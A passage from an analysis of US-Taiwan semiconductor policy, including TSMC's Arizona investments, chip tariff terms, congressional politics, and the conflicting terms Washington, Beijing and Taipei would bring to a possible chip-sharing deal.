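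### What Washington has already agreed

Since January 2026, American policy has aimed to produce chips in the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment* sets out that month's deal with Taiwan. Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in chips, energy and AI in the United States, and Taiwan's government will guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit. In return, the United States will cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%.

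The deal also rewards chipmakers for building in the United States. While a company is building new American capacity, it may import 2.5 times that capacity free of any special chip tariff, and the allowance falls to 1.5 times once the project is finished. A company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could import chips from 50,000 wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. To keep the larger allowance, it would have to start another fab. A company that used its whole final allowance would make 40% of its tariff-free American supply in the United States, the share Lutnick has often named as his goal.

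TSMC has promised to invest more than any other company. It first committed $65 billion to Arizona, then added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The $265 billion total is meant to pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants.

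Trump gave a higher figure, $365 billion, at the groundbreaking on 4 December, after TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, spoke of an additional $100 billion. Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026) reported that TSMC then explained Wei meant the money it had announced in July. 凤凰网's *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (2026) reported that a White House official repeated Trump's figure after the correction. TSMC's figure is the one to use because TSMC would be spending the money.

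In December 2025 Washington also launched Pax Silica, a group of partners meant to secure the supply of chips and the materials that go into them. The State Department lists 25 signatories, including the European Union, Japan and South Korea. It lists Taiwan only as a "Non-Signatory Participant", because Taiwan endorsed the principles through a separate joint statement with the United States in January. The Stimson Center describes that statement as a commitment to economic security and technological progress through partnership.

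Pax Silica would be poorly suited to a shared-access arrangement, since the group exists largely to reduce its members' dependence on China. Taiwan's place in the group also shows how cautious friendly governments are about the island's status, because Taiwan isn't a signatory even though it makes the chips and China isn't a member.

### Politics in Washington

American writers disagree about Taiwan, but most oppose sharing its chips. The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) argued before the May summit that Taiwan should not be up for negotiation between Trump and Xi, because a country that wants to win the AI race can't let its rival control the chip industry that AI depends on.

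Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, welcomes the Arizona fabs but fears that TSMC's money will work like a bribe, giving Americans a stake in the company and so pulling them into a war with a nuclear power. He doesn't think protecting factories in Taiwan could justify American intervention. On this view, Washington should be less involved with the island's industry, and a treaty that made the United States a guarantor would involve it more.

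The Council on Foreign Relations article comes closest to the case for sharing but stops well short of offering Beijing a quota. It recommends that Washington use its own dependence on Taiwan to explain to Beijing why stability on the island makes business sense.

It would be hard to persuade Congress to accept such an offer. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee voted to compel Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify about how restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, although he had already agreed to appear on 17 December, according to The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026). Republicans led the inquiry, even though Lutnick serves a Republican president. Republican senator Jim Banks said Nvidia's recklessness had put chips in the hands of America's enemies.

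Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. That probably won't make sharing easier, because members of both parties sponsor the bills to tighten chip controls. Trump would be asking his opponents to approve a deal with China that many in his own party dislike. A treaty that ended arms sales to Taiwan would also conflict with the Taiwan Relations Act. Congress would have to change the law, and Taiwan's supporters in both parties would try to block the change.

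### How much production will move

Forecasts of how much chipmaking will leave Taiwan differ partly because they measure different things. TechNews' *川普再提台灣，稱卸任前 40% 至 60% 晶片製造落腳美國* (2026) reports Trump's July forecast that 40% to 60% of chip manufacturing will be in the United States before he leaves office. Modern Diplomacy's *Taiwan Seeks Strategic AI Role in U.S. Trade Deal* gives Lutnick's January target and Taiwanese officials' estimate. Lutnick made another forecast at the December groundbreaking, where he also said that Americans had been getting less than 2% of their cutting-edge chips from US fabs when Trump took office.

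| Forecast | What it measures | American share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, July 2026 | Chip manufacturing | 40% to 60% | End of his term, in January 2029 |
| Lutnick, January 2026 | Taiwan's chip supply chain | Up to 40% | – |
| Lutnick, December 2026 | Cutting-edge chips that Americans use | 40%, later 50% | – |
| Taiwanese officials, January 2026 | Advanced chips made in Taiwan and the United States | 20% | 2036 |

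Lutnick's December forecast and the Taiwanese one could both come true. Suppose TSMC makes 100,000 advanced wafers a month, 80,000 of them in Taiwan and 20,000 in Arizona. If American users take 50,000 wafers, including all 20,000 from Arizona, then 40% of their chips come from American fabs while 80% of production is in Taiwan.

Trump's forecast is much less likely to come true. A fab takes two or three years to build, so the one TSMC started in December may not produce anything before he leaves office. The Council on Foreign Relations article also cites shortages of labour and water. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026) reports that Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity on the island. ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026) reports that he cited plans for 16 fabs in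 Taiwan. Kung has a political motive to reassure Taiwanese voters, but the construction schedule supports his claim.

Taiwan's government has decided to accept TSMC's expansion in the United States as long as the company keeps growing at home. When TSMC increased its US commitment in July, the cabinet said that it respected companies that expanded to meet demand and that it would support more fabs in Taiwan (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home*).

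### Would relocation replace sharing?

If most advanced production moved to Arizona, Washington would have little reason to make concessions to China to protect Taiwan's fabs. According to the Taiwanese forecast, that won't happen for at least ten years. An attack on Taiwan in 2036 would still stop four-fifths of Taiwanese and American advanced production, and the engineers who develop TSMC's new processes would be in Hsinchu. The Arizona fabs could keep making existing chips, but the next generation would be hard to develop.

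Moving only part of production could make war more or less likely. In the earlier example under export controls, China attacks because the political value of Taiwan and the gain from denying its chips total 90, while the cost of war and China's own lost access total 85. If a fifth of production moves and the gain from denial falls in proportion, from 30 to 24, the first total drops to 84 and China holds back. But Washington might also become less willing to fight for an island it needed less. If that lowered the cost of war from 80 to 75, the second total would fall to 80 and China would attack.

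Roy worries about this second effect. He recalls that Vivek Ramaswamy, a Republican presidential candidate, suggested in 2023 that the United States could abandon Taiwan once it no longer needed the island's chips. He also doubts that Trump values Taiwan for the strategic reasons that moved earlier presidents. If he is right, Taiwan needs some other protection before the Arizona fabs are finished, and sharing becomes more urgent for Taipei while Washington grows less interested in it. If China also sees a limited time to act, that period would fall in the same years.

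If production moved to Arizona, Washington could license chip sales from there without consulting Taipei, and the current rules already favour exports from the United States. Chinese companies would then depend on good relations with the United States and have no particular stake in the factories in Tainan. A deal meant to protect Taiwan would therefore have to reserve capacity in Taiwan.

### Where the minimum terms conflict

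The table gives the least that each government would probably insist on, judging by its laws and statements.

| Issue | Taipei | Beijing | Washington | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Its elected government can refuse | Nothing that treats Taiwan as a state | No settlement by force | Taipei's veto looks like sovereignty to Beijing |
| Status | No change without the voters' approval | Unification stays possible | No endorsement of Beijing's claim | Permanent neutrality |
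| Supply | Newest processes stay in Taiwan | Freedom to favour Chinese chipmakers, and orders that Washington can't easily cancel | American customers come first, and sales can stop | A secure supply for Beijing is a lost lever for Washington |
| Place of production | Most fabs remain on the island | No further drain to the United States | A large share in Arizona | How fast the fabs move |
| Arms and force | Continued arms purchases | Fewer American arms, and the right to use force | No attack or blockade | Both military promises |

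Some of these conflicts are about amounts, so the governments could bargain over them. Washington and Taipei have already bargained over TSMC's expansion in Arizona, where the company is building more than Taiwan first expected but less than Trump has announced. A supply agreement could guarantee Beijing's supply for two or three years and let Washington stop deliveries after that.

The conflict over consent is harder to resolve because there is no compromise between giving Taipei the power to refuse and denying it. If Taipei had that power, Beijing would be bargaining with a government it says does not exist, but without it the arrangement would be the carve-up that critics fear. The governments might avoid this problem if TSMC signed the supply contracts and Taiwan's legislature approved them as ordinary domestic business. Beijing could then say it had dealt only with a company, while Taiwanese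 lawmakers could still reject the contracts.

The dispute over Beijing's right to use force cannot be avoided in the same way. Beijing could promise not to blockade the island for five years without giving up its claim, but it has never accepted even a temporary limit like this. Washington and Taipei would have little reason to share the chips without such a limit.

An agreement would also have to outlast the leaders who made it. Taiwan elects a president in January 2028, and the United States does in November. Xi, who faces no voters, could reasonably ask whether a promise from Trump and Lai would still hold in 2029.
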